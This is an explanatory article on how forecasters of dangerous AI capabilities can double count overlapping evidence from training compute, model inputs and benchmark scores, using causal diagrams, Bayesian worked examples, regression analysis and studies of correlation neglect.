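# Double counting in AI capability forecasts: adding compute, parameters and training data to benchmark scores

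## What is double counting in forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities?

Developers, regulators and outside researchers try to estimate whether an AI model has, or will soon have, a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as skilled help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They use two kinds of evidence: inputs, such as the amount of computation and data used to train the model, and benchmark scores, which are the model's results on fixed sets of test tasks. Double counting means giving two of these predictors the full weight each would deserve alone, even though they partly convey the same information. This can happen with inputs and scores because inputs partly cause scores. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher, so a forecaster who raises an estimate once for the computation and again for the score may have raised it twice for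 the same reason.

### One model and its evidence

A forecaster might want to know whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could give real help with a serious cyberattack. The model is a convenient example because DeepSeek published the figures, which many developers do not. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public record on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had one.

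Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, but only 49 billion are active at any moment, because only a few of the network's many specialised parts ("experts") process each token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens in its main phase of training.

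Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a developer does not report it, parameters and tokens give a fair estimate, by a rule that Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a research organisation's database of AI models, explains. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and in a network of experts only the active parameters count:

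6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an answer about 33 times too large. The estimate also leaves out the training DeepSeek did after the main phase. It is just under 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU law presumes a model above that level matches the most advanced ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran V4-Pro on nine benchmarks. Three of the scores appear below next to the inputs. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

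| Quantity | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | Input |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | Input |
| Training compute | about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Input |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | Benchmark score |
| Software engineering tasks (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | Benchmark score |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | Benchmark score |
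| Help with a serious real-world cyberattack | unknown | Dangerous capability |

The last row would stay uncertain even after much more realistic testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) tested a different model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. But the network has no active defenders, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a workable route. How far this result applies to a company with a security team is a matter of judgement.

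### The causal diagram

The simplest picture of how these quantities hang together has three arrows, each meaning that a change in one thing produces a change in the next:

- inputs → latent capability
- latent capability → benchmark scores
- latent capability → dangerous capability

Latent capability is the ability that benchmark scores measure with error and that nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for the first two arrows. One comes from scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's size to its performance, and the other comes from the statistical models psychologists use to infer mental abilities from test answers.

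CAISI uses an explicit formula for how capability affects scores. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits this formula to all the results at once to give each model a single rating, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800, give or take 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260, so its odds of solving any given task are roughly twelve times V4-Pro's.

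That rating is still an estimate, and measured ability can differ greatly from actual ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With no change to its training but better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that testers add to a model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

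The diagram is a simplification, and many of its assumptions lie in the arrows it leaves out. It has no arrow straight from inputs to the dangerous capability, so in the diagram, compute can make a model a better attacker only by raising its general ability. That is probably not quite true, because a developer could add security manuals to the training data and improve attack skill with little change in general ability. The diagram also treats what may be several abilities as one. As a baseline, it is enough to define four terms that the rest of the subject depends on. The first three definitions follow *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022), a guide to choosing variables for a regression.

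A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Latent capability mediates between compute and attack skill. Longer training makes a model better at analyzing code in general, which helps it find more flaws to exploit.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Answering chemistry questions doesn't help a model break into a network, but models that are good at one tend to be good at the other because both depend on latent capability. Latent capability is therefore a confounder for these two skills, although it is a mediator for another pair of variables.

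A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make its causes correlate when they otherwise would not. Capability is a common effect of compute, training data quality and other factors. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that performs about as well as V4-Pro before fine-tuning, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and attributes this partly to better data selection. Among models chosen for equal capability, the smaller ones will therefore tend to have better data. This correlation would appear even if developers generally chose model size and data quality independently.

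One variable *screens off* another when knowing the first means the second adds nothing to the prediction. The term is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm only because a drop in air pressure causes both, so anyone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The same holds for a chain of causes. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines (1991), in *Causal inference*, state that a cause which works only through a mediator is statistically independent of its effect once the mediator is given. On the diagram, a forecaster who knew a model's latent capability exactly could therefore ignore its compute.

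No forecaster knows a model's true capability, which benchmark scores measure only imperfectly. Cinelli and colleagues point out that holding an effect of a variable fixed partly holds the variable itself fixed. Knowing the scores therefore removes part of what compute adds to the forecast. Compute would add nothing if the test were perfect and would keep its full weight if the test were worthless. Actual benchmarks lie somewhere between, and a forecaster double counts by giving compute its full weight when the scores already measure capability well.

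### Three errors under one name

People use "double counting" for at least three different mistakes, and the remedies differ.

*Adding overlapping evidence* is double counting in the strict sense. The forecaster starts from a low probability that V4-Pro can help with a serious attack, raises it because 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a lot of compute, then raises it again because the model scored 90% on the science questions, as if the two were independent. But a model trained with that much compute would usually do well on science questions, so the score adds new evidence only to the extent that it is higher or lower than the forecaster would expect from the compute. The same error can make a model look safer than the evidence warrants, if the forecaster gives full weight to both low compute and low scores.

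A scorecard with separate rows for parameters, tokens and compute contains only two pieces of information, because the compute estimate is the other two multiplied together. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and it warns users to exclude those estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. A forecaster who added such an estimate to the scores would be counting the scores twice. Scores can also overlap with one another. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from a single measurement programme, which makes the record as concentrated as one drawn equally from fewer than two sources.

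Forecasters can still use inputs and scores together. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting who may use powerful models, lists training compute, benchmark performance and dangerous-capability tests as complementary indicators, but does not add them up. It uses compute only to set a floor and proposes that the dangerous-capability tests dominate where the stakes rise. A regression that fits both predictors at once, on enough models, also avoids double counting because it divides the information they share between them. The problem arises when someone sets the weights by hand, or takes them from two separate one-variable regressions and adds the results.

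*Fixing a mediator* is a mistake about what a regression coefficient means. Suppose that ten times the compute raises ability by one unit, and that each unit of ability raises the success rate of attacks by ten percentage points. The total effect of the extra compute is then ten points. If a researcher fits a regression with both compute and ability, the compute coefficient is zero, because among equally able models the ones with more compute attack no better. Zero is the correct direct effect, which is the effect of compute when ability, the mediator, is held fixed. Reading it as "compute does not matter for danger" is what Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. If the researcher uses an imperfect benchmark score instead of true ability, the coefficient falls between zero and ten.

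*Fixing a collider* can be worse, since it produces correlations that point the wrong way. Cinelli and colleagues describe a known case from epidemiology, in which low-birth-weight babies whose mothers smoked died less often than those whose mothers did not. A plausible explanation is that a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, which may be deadlier. Similarly, suppose that a large stock of code and security write-ups in the training data raises both a model's general ability and its attack skill. Among equally able models, those trained with less compute had richer data, and they attack better because of it. The compute coefficient turns negative, although extra compute has made no model a worse attacker. This can happen in the same regression that fixed the mediator, because ability is both a mediator and a collider.

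Choosing which results to show can condition on a collider, even if nobody runs a regression. A model's score on a test depends on both its ability and how well the test happens to suit it, so a set of tests picked for high scores will overstate the model's ability. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as American models that were then two months old. On a partly non-public suite that CAISI had committed to in advance, it looked similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The comparison cannot establish what caused this gap, but selecting benchmarks by their results would produce one like it.

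Adding overlapping evidence makes the forecast itself less accurate, whereas the two regression mistakes often leave the forecast unharmed and mainly distort the explanation. In the example with the security write-ups, the negative coefficient on compute improves prediction, because low compute at a given level of ability is a sign of rich data. The coefficient becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict the effect of a policy, for instance to argue that a cap on training compute would achieve nothing or even backfire.

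### Three forecasting questions

The predictors that belong in a forecast depend on the question the forecaster is asking. Much confusion about compute and benchmarks comes from mixing up different questions.

Benchmark scores are the first evidence to use when judging what a tested model can do, starting with scores on tasks close to the feared harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a statistical model, fitted to past trials with human subjects, that would use benchmark scores alone to estimate how much a new version of an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm. It suggests combining general coding tests with exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks, and using a different set of tests for biological risks. Compute and data are useful only for estimating what the scores miss, which may be a good deal. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a test result is a lower bound, because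 better elicitation might have revealed more capability in the same model.

A model that nobody has trained yet has no benchmark scores, so a forecaster has to rely on its planned inputs and the record of earlier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). It extrapolates from this trend but warns that a slowdown in compute growth could change it. The trend already includes the effect of years of growing compute, so a forecaster who extends it and then adds a bonus because the next model will use more compute counts that growth twice. A correction is justified only if compute grows faster or slower than it did in the past.

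*What would more compute change?* This question is about an intervention in which the same developer uses the same recipe with more compute, and everything else is left to change as a result. The predictors must exclude benchmark scores and measured ability, however well they predict, because compute affects them. They must include factors that affect both compute and ability. For example, a rich laboratory buys more chips and also hires better researchers, and a comparison that ignores this attributes the researchers' contribution to compute. Comparing models within a family, made by one developer with one recipe, removes much of this problem. V4-Flash, a smaller model in the same family as V4-Pro, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of V4-Pro's compute. The difference between these two models is much closer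 to the effect of compute than the difference between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, where the data also changed. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) builds on the related hypothesis that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

Public records of the leading models are a poor substitute for such comparisons. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a measured time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. A line fitted to those seven points cannot separate the effect of compute from that of the algorithms and data that improved over the same years.

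## How much does counting shared evidence twice distort a probability?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using evidence, gives the size of the error. The rule is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A forecaster updates the odds by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model has the dangerous capability, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model lacks the capability. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 6 makes them six times as high.

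### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a new model has a dangerous capability. On one benchmark, 90% of models with the capability get a high score, as do 15% of models without it. A high score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.15 = 6. It raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

The forecaster then learns that the model's training compute was high. Suppose that 80% of high scorers and 15% of low scorers have high compute, and that these shares are the same for models with and without the capability. Compute then matters only through the score, so the score screens it off. To find the likelihood ratio of compute alone, the forecaster has to average over high and low scorers:

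- with the capability: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.735
- without it: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.248

The ratio is about 3. A forecaster who knew the compute but not the score would be right to multiply the odds by it, and would get 43%. But a forecaster who has already counted the score and then also multiplies by 3 gets odds of about 4.5, or 82%.

The correct calculation follows from the chain rule: the probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. Writing D for the dangerous capability, S for a high score and C for high compute, the combined ratio is

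P(S and C | D) / P(S and C | not D) = [P(S | D) / P(S | not D)] × [P(C | S, D) / P(C | S, not D)]

The last bracket is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the combined ratio is 6 and the probability stays at 60%. The order makes no difference, so the forecaster also gets 6 by starting with compute. Compute then has a ratio of about 3, and the score has a ratio of only about 2 because a high score is less surprising in a model with high compute.

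Counting models gives the same result. Out of 1,000 models that fit these assumptions, 200 have the capability:

| Score | Compute | Models | With the capability | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 240 | 144 | 60% |
| High | Low | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Low | High | 105 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Low | Low | 595 | 17 | 2.9% |

Double counting also distorts the probabilities in the other rows. For a model with a low score and low compute, multiplying the two separate ratios gives 1.0%, about a third of the true figure. For a model with a high score and low compute, it gives 35% when the true figure is 60%. That may be the most worrying case, since the forecaster wrongly marks down a small, efficiently trained model for its size.

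In practice, compute usually adds a little information beyond the benchmark score. Suppose that among high-scoring models, 84% of those with the capability have high compute, compared with 70% of those without it. Given the high score, high compute then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises the probability from 60% to 64%. Multiplying the separate ratios for score and compute would raise it to 83%.

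Medical researchers have long had the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second detects more of the infections the first caught and fewer of those it missed. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* therefore uses the chain rule to estimate each test's accuracy given the results of the earlier ones.

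Researchers can also check the assumption of independence. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* fitted a model to the results of five tests for a bacterial infection, assuming that a patient's results were independent given their true disease status. The model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did.

### Where the error enters in practice

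Few forecasters multiply likelihood ratios explicitly, but adding points on a scorecard can amount to the same thing. If one point stands for a doubling of the odds, the high score in the example is worth 2.6 points and high compute on its own is worth 1.6. Adding them gives 4.2, although the two together are worth only 2.6. Adding rows for parameters and training tokens, each worth as much as compute, would increase the error and raise the total to the equivalent of a probability of about 98%. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak test eventually gives a near-certain diagnosis, but only if the repetitions are conditionally independent.

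The overlap between expert opinions is harder to see. Suppose three experts start from the same 20% probability and the same scaling trend, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each adds a private observation with a ratio of 1.5. Each reports 53%. A forecaster who treats the reports as independent applies the combined ratio of 4.5 three times and gets 96%. The right method counts the trend and each private observation once, which gives 72%.

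Professional statisticians made a similar mistake in the 2016 US presidential election. Pre-election polls and early-voting tallies both pointed to a win for Hillary Clinton, and their agreement gave the forecasters "a false feeling of near-certainty" (Gelman 2016, *Election forecasting updating error*). Gelman's model with Kremp allowed for correlated polling errors between states, though perhaps not strongly enough, and treated the errors in the early-voting estimates as unrelated. It wrongly put Clinton's chance of winning close to 100%. In a follow-up the next day, Gelman (2016) estimated the error in the polls at only about 2%, or perhaps 3%, which was enough to make the forecast wrong because the error was shared.

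A prior can also already include the evidence. Suppose a forecaster looks at the best recent models, all of them high scorers, and finds that 60% have the capability. That is a reasonable prior for the next model of this kind. But if the forecaster then multiplies the odds by 6 because the next model scores highly, the probability rises to 90%, when it should stay at 60%.

The mistake is harder to see when the prior comes from a trend line. Suppose the benchmark trend makes a forecaster 90% sure that the next model will score highly, and that the trend has no other bearing on the capability. From the table, the prior should already be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2.9%, or about 54%. A high score then raises the probability only to 60%. The likelihood ratio has shrunk from 6 to about 1.3 because the forecaster already expected a high score. A forecaster who builds a prior from benchmark trends should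 update on how far the new score departs from the trend.

Someone with a stake in the outcome could exploit these errors. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) summarises a theoretical result by Levy and colleagues that a sender of many suitably correlated signals can lead a receiver who ignores the correlation to almost any belief. A developer that chooses which of many overlapping benchmarks to publish is in a somewhat similar position, although real readers are unlikely to ignore correlation completely.

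### Why fitting both predictors together avoids the error

A regression on both score and compute estimates the coefficient for compute by comparing models that have the same score. In the table, 60% of high scorers have the capability whether their compute is high or low, and the share among low scorers does not vary with compute either. The regression therefore gives compute a coefficient of zero and predicts a 60% chance of the capability for a model with a high score and high compute.

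A regression on the score alone predicts 60% for a high scorer, 40 points above the 20% average. A regression on compute alone predicts 43% for a high-compute model, 23 points above the average. Each prediction is correct for someone who knows only that predictor. But adding both increments to the average gives 83%, which counts shared evidence twice, because most of the high-compute models that raised the second prediction are the same high scorers that raised the first.

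The formula for a joint linear regression shows the correction. When all variables are on a common scale with a standard deviation of one, the coefficient on compute is

(r_CD − r_SC × r_SD) / (1 − r_SC²)

where each r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The numerator takes the correlation between compute and the capability and subtracts the part that runs through the score. In the 1,000 models, compute correlates 0.41 with the capability, while the score correlates 0.63 with compute and 0.65 with the capability. Since 0.63 × 0.65 is also 0.41, nothing remains.

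Joint fitting needs enough models that are high on one predictor and low on another. Only 60 of the 1,000 models have a high score and low compute, so a sample of 30 would contain about two of them, and one unusual model could change the compute coefficient a lot. A forecaster who raises the regression's output by hand because a model used a lot of compute also still counts compute twice.

### How people handle overlapping evidence

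Psychologists and economists call the tendency to treat correlated signals as independent *correlation neglect*. The clearest demonstration is Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate of equal quality. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three from the averages.

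In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those messages gives 9.88, which is too high because all four include A's estimate of 12. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In a task with larger numbers, where the best answer was about 38,900 and simple averaging gave about 25,600, the median was roughly 38,900 in the first group and 30,300 in the second.

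The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. The bias cost participants about €2.70, almost half of what they could expect to earn from accuracy. Tripling the stakes made them spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost fully or ignored it almost fully.

The size of the effect varied between runs. The online appendix of Enke and Zimmermann measures it on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (simple averaging). The median was 0.68 in the main experiment and 0.65 with tripled stakes, but 0.39 in a robustness check and 0.24 in a run that let participants start whenever they had finished reading the instructions. Participants clustered at the two ends of the scale, so a modest change in who takes part can move the median a long way. The existence of the bias is therefore better established than any particular estimate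 of its size.

Further variations suggest that the bias comes more from failing to notice the overlap than from difficulty with the arithmetic. The bias disappeared with only two computers and one average, although that version was very easy because the average was the right answer. It returned when the researchers kept the two computers but sent more messages built from the same two numbers. In the original, harder setting, it shrank substantially when participants alternated between overlapping and independent messages, which drew attention to the difference. This is a reason for forecasters to write down where each piece of evidence comes from before weighting it.

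People may not learn from experience that double counting is a mistake. In the task with estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, the true number was 10, so the people who double counted came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. In this experiment, double counting gave answers that were right on average but swung too far in both directions, and a few outcomes are not enough to show that.

In a more realistic test, Enke and Zimmermann gave participants newspaper reports of German growth forecasts. One research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and had also issued its own, and participants again partly counted the institute twice. A reader who consults several AI forecasts that all draw on one scaling trend is in a similar situation.

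Later experiments have also found this bias, but not in every case. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019), 172 participants in Amsterdam and Toronto received ten forecasts of a company's earnings. Some forecasts were independent, and others were correlated to a degree that varied between sessions. Participants gave too much weight to strongly and moderately correlated forecasts but too little to weakly correlated ones.

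This happened because people misjudged precision as well as correlation. When five independent forecasts are combined with five more precise but correlated ones, using Hossain and Okui's variances, the correlated group should get 28% of the weight if the correlation is strong and 61% if it is weak. Someone who ignores correlation gives it 65% in both cases, which is far too much when the correlation is strong but nearly right when it is weak. Participants also gave the more precise forecasts too little weight for their precision, and when correlation was weak, this error outweighed the error of neglecting correlation. The published version, Hossain and Okui (2024), reports additional experiments that support the same pattern.

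Groups do not reliably remove the bias. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) gave 2,153 online participants 15 reasoning problems, including a version of the computer task. Participants could then bet on their answers, bid on them in an auction or vote for them in a committee. For several biases, people who made mistakes were less confident, so their errors counted for less, but this hardly happened for correlation neglect. Motives can also affect how people judge repeated evidence. In *Motivated mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2024) found that people generally underestimated how redundant identical signals were, and judged redundancy asymmetrically when the signals concerned their own IQ test results.

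None of these participants were forecasting AI capabilities, and most faced abstract puzzles with a known structure. Professionals may do better because they know the field, or worse because nobody tells them how their sources overlap.

### The cost of discarding evidence

Ignoring compute whenever a score is available avoids double counting, but it loses accuracy if compute carries any information beyond the score. In the version of the example where compute keeps a ratio of 1.2, high scorers with high compute have the capability 64% of the time, and those with low compute have it 44% of the time. A forecaster who uses the score alone gives both groups 60%.

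Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model has the capability and 0 if it doesn't. Among high scorers, the correct method has an error of 0.233. Ignoring compute raises it to 0.240, and double counting raises it to 0.266. Double counting therefore adds nearly five times as much error as ignoring compute, but the comparison depends on how much the evidence from compute and the score overlaps. If compute kept its full ratio of 3 whatever the score, the right forecast would be 82%, and a forecaster who ignored compute would be 22 points too low.

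*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related distinction in a mathematical model of a person who combines their own judgement with an AI system's. When the two overlap, the AI's signal adds less than an independent one would, and the person then counts the shared part twice. Better reasoning can remove only the second problem. When there is no overlap, treating the signals as independent is correct.

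People also discard useful information. After participants made their first estimate, Hossain and Okui showed them the average estimate of everyone in the session, each of whom had seen different forecasts. Participants should have adopted that average, which already included their own estimate, but they kept 19% to 26% of the weight on their own number. Simple averaging of expert forecasts can also waste information. The three experts who each report 53% average 53%, but properly combining their private observations with the shared trend gives 72%.

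## What does the compute coefficient mean once a benchmark score is in the regression?

A regression that includes both compute and a benchmark score avoids double counting, but its compute coefficient is easy to misread. The coefficient is the expected difference in dangerous capability between two models with the same score when one used a unit more compute (for example, ten times as much). It doesn't measure the full effect of a developer using more compute, because the extra compute would also change the score.

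### Total and direct effects

*Statistical Rethinking*, a lecture course by the anthropologist Richard McElreath, introduces the problem by asking how grandparents' education affects their grandchildren's. It may have an indirect effect through the parents, because educated people tend to raise educated children, and a direct effect, for instance when grandparents help with homework. The total effect includes both.

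Cinelli and colleagues define both effects in terms of interventions. The total effect is how much the outcome changes when an intervention raises the cause by one unit and everything that depends on the cause responds. The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when a second intervention also keeps the mediator at its old value. A regression instead compares cases that happen to have the same value of the mediator, and those cases may differ in other ways.

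McElreath simulated 200 families to show how much this matters. In the simulation, one unit of grandparents' education adds one unit to the parents', and one unit of parents' education adds one unit to the child's. Grandparents' education has no direct effect on the child's, so its total effect of 1 comes entirely through the parents. Parents and children also share a neighbourhood, where the grandparents do not live. It raises the education of both parents and children by two units if it is good and lowers it by two if it is bad.

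*The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a reworking of the matching chapter in McElreath's textbook, fits the regressions. With grandparents' and parents' education as the predictors, the coefficient for grandparents is −0.84 (95% interval −1.04 to −0.62), as if educated grandparents held children back. This happens because parents can reach a given level of education either through their own parents or through a good neighbourhood. Among equally educated parents, those whose own parents had little education are more likely to live in a good neighbourhood, which also helps their children. Once the regression includes the neighbourhood, the coefficient moves to −0.04, close to the true direct effect. A researcher without neighbourhood data could not make that correction, but could still estimate the grandparents' total effect by leaving parents' education out of the regression.

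### When compute acts only through the score

Compute is in the position of the grandparents, and general ability is in the position of the parents. Write C for a model's compute, S for its score and D for its dangerous capability, each measured as a difference from the average model. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the score measure general ability perfectly, so that S can stand for both. If compute acts only through ability, then

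S = C + other causes of ability

D = S + other causes of dangerous capability

Suppose the other causes are independent of compute and of each other. A regression of D on compute alone then gives the total effect, +1. A regression on both compute and the score reproduces the second equation, with a coefficient of 1 for the score and, as in the earlier case of a fixed mediator, 0 for compute.

Few people have a use for this direct effect of zero. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) point out that a direct effect involves a combination of interventions, and that some combinations are unlike anything anyone would consider in practice. For example, a developer would have to make the model worse in some other way to use ten times the compute with no gain in ability.

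### An unmeasured training recipe

The neighbourhood also has a counterpart in AI. Let R be the quality of a developer's training recipe, meaning its choice of data and training methods. As in the earlier example of code and security write-ups, a good recipe raises general ability and also adds attack skill beyond what that ability would account for:

S = C + R

D = S + R

Nobody outside the company has measured R, but anyone who knows the score and the compute can work it out, because R = S − C. Substituting this into the second equation gives

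D = S + (S − C) = 2S − C

The coefficient for compute is now −1. Four models show where it comes from.

| Model | Compute C | Recipe R | Score S | Dangerous capability D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Models 2 and 3 have the same score. Model 3 used two units less compute and is two units more dangerous, because it needed a better recipe to reach that score. The coefficient of −1 comes from this comparison, but extra compute doesn't make any of these models safer. If the developer of Model 3 kept its recipe and used as much compute as Model 1, the capability would rise from 1 to 3, so the total effect of compute is +1 per unit. The direct effect is 0, because compute does not appear in the equation D = S + R.

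As a forecasting tool, the regression works very well. In the four models, and in any larger population where C and R are independent and each has a variance of 1, the best linear forecasts do as follows:

| Predictors | Forecast of D | Variance of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | C | 4 |
| Score | 1.5 × S | 0.5 |
| Score and compute | 2 × S − C | 0 |

Adding compute to the score removes all of the remaining error, because the two together determine how much of the score came from the recipe. The error falls to zero only because the example has no noise. If causes unrelated to C and R added 0.3 to the variance of D, the errors in the last two rows would be 0.8 and 0.3, and the coefficients would stay the same.

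An intervention can have an effect of −1, but it changes both compute and the recipe. If a developer adds a unit of compute and worsens its recipe by a unit, the score stays the same and the capability changes by 1 − 2 = −1. Conversely, if a developer loses a unit of compute to a legal cap and regains its old score through a better recipe, its model becomes one unit more dangerous, because the better recipe adds two units and the lost compute removes one.

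The score's coefficient is also misleading. It is 2, although a unit of general ability adds only one unit of dangerous capability if the recipe does not change. The two distortions cancel when compute and the score change together, as they would in reality. One more unit of compute raises the score by one, so the forecast changes by −1 + 2 × 1 = +1, which is the total effect. In McElreath's families, the same sum is −0.84 + 1.79 × 1 = 0.95, close to the true total of 1. The forecast is wrong only if someone changes the compute in the formula without updating the score.

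The negative sign does not depend on these particular numbers. Cinelli and colleagues give the general result for this diagram, with all variables on a scale where the standard deviation is one. If a is the effect of compute on the score, b the effect of the recipe on the score, and c the direct effect of the recipe on the capability, the coefficient for compute is

−(a × b × c) / (1 − a²)

This distortion is negative whenever all three effects are positive. Any direct effect of compute is added to it, and a large enough positive effect could make the coefficient positive. A coefficient near zero might therefore also mean that a positive direct effect and the negative distortion roughly cancel.

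Measuring the recipe would solve the problem. A regression of D on compute and recipe gives D = C + 2R, where the coefficient for compute is its total effect. But König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that developers often keep the mix of training data secret, even for models whose parameters anyone can download. They add that recording the proportions of different data sources for a single model can take thousands of numbers, and that few training runs are fully documented.

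Leaving the score out gives the true effect of compute only if compute and recipe are independent. They probably are not, since rich developers can afford both. If their correlation is 0.6, a regression on compute alone gives a coefficient of 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, more than double the true effect of 1. The regression with the score still gives −1, so neither regression gives the true effect.

### Good and bad controls

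A control is a variable that researchers add to a regression to bring the coefficient they care about closer to the effect they want to estimate. Cinelli and colleagues show that adding a control can also move the coefficient further from that effect, depending on where the variable sits in the causal diagram. For a total effect, a set of controls should block every non-causal path between the cause and the outcome, leave the causal paths alone and open no new non-causal ones. The table applies their rules to the effect of compute on a dangerous capability, with invented examples.

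| Variable added | Place in the diagram | Result for the compute coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's research talent | Common cause of compute and capability | Removes confounding |
| General ability | Mediator | Removes the effect itself |
| A benchmark score | Effect of the mediator | Removes part of the effect |
| Security data chosen without regard to compute | Separate cause of the capability | No bias, often a more precise estimate |
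| The local price of chips | Cause of compute only | No bias, but a less precise estimate |
| Access limits imposed because the model is dangerous | Effect of the capability | Biased |

The third row is the usual situation, because no score measures ability perfectly. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) calls overcontrol bias "overadjustment bias" and works out its size in a linear model. If the noise in the score has the same variance as ability does among models with equal compute, adding the score halves the compute coefficient. If the noise has a ninth of that variance, the coefficient falls to a tenth of the total effect.

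Schisterman and colleagues then measured the change in about 10 million American births from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies. Controlling for birth weight lowered the ratio to 2.03. They argue that birth weight is a stand-in for the baby's development in the womb, which smoking harms, so the lower figure leaves out part of the damage.

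A drop like this can occur whether the control removed confounding bias or part of the effect, so researchers need knowledge of the subject to tell which happened. Some researchers keep a control if adding it moves the main coefficient, and by that test they would have kept birth weight. For AI models, the order of events helps. A developer trains a model before anyone can test it, so the finished model's score cannot have caused its compute.

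Adding the price of chips to the regression increases the bias in the compute coefficient if an unmeasured confounder remains. Among developers who face the same price, compute varies less, and a larger share of the remaining variation comes from the confounder. If the price accounts for half the variance in compute, adding it doubles the bias from the confounder. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

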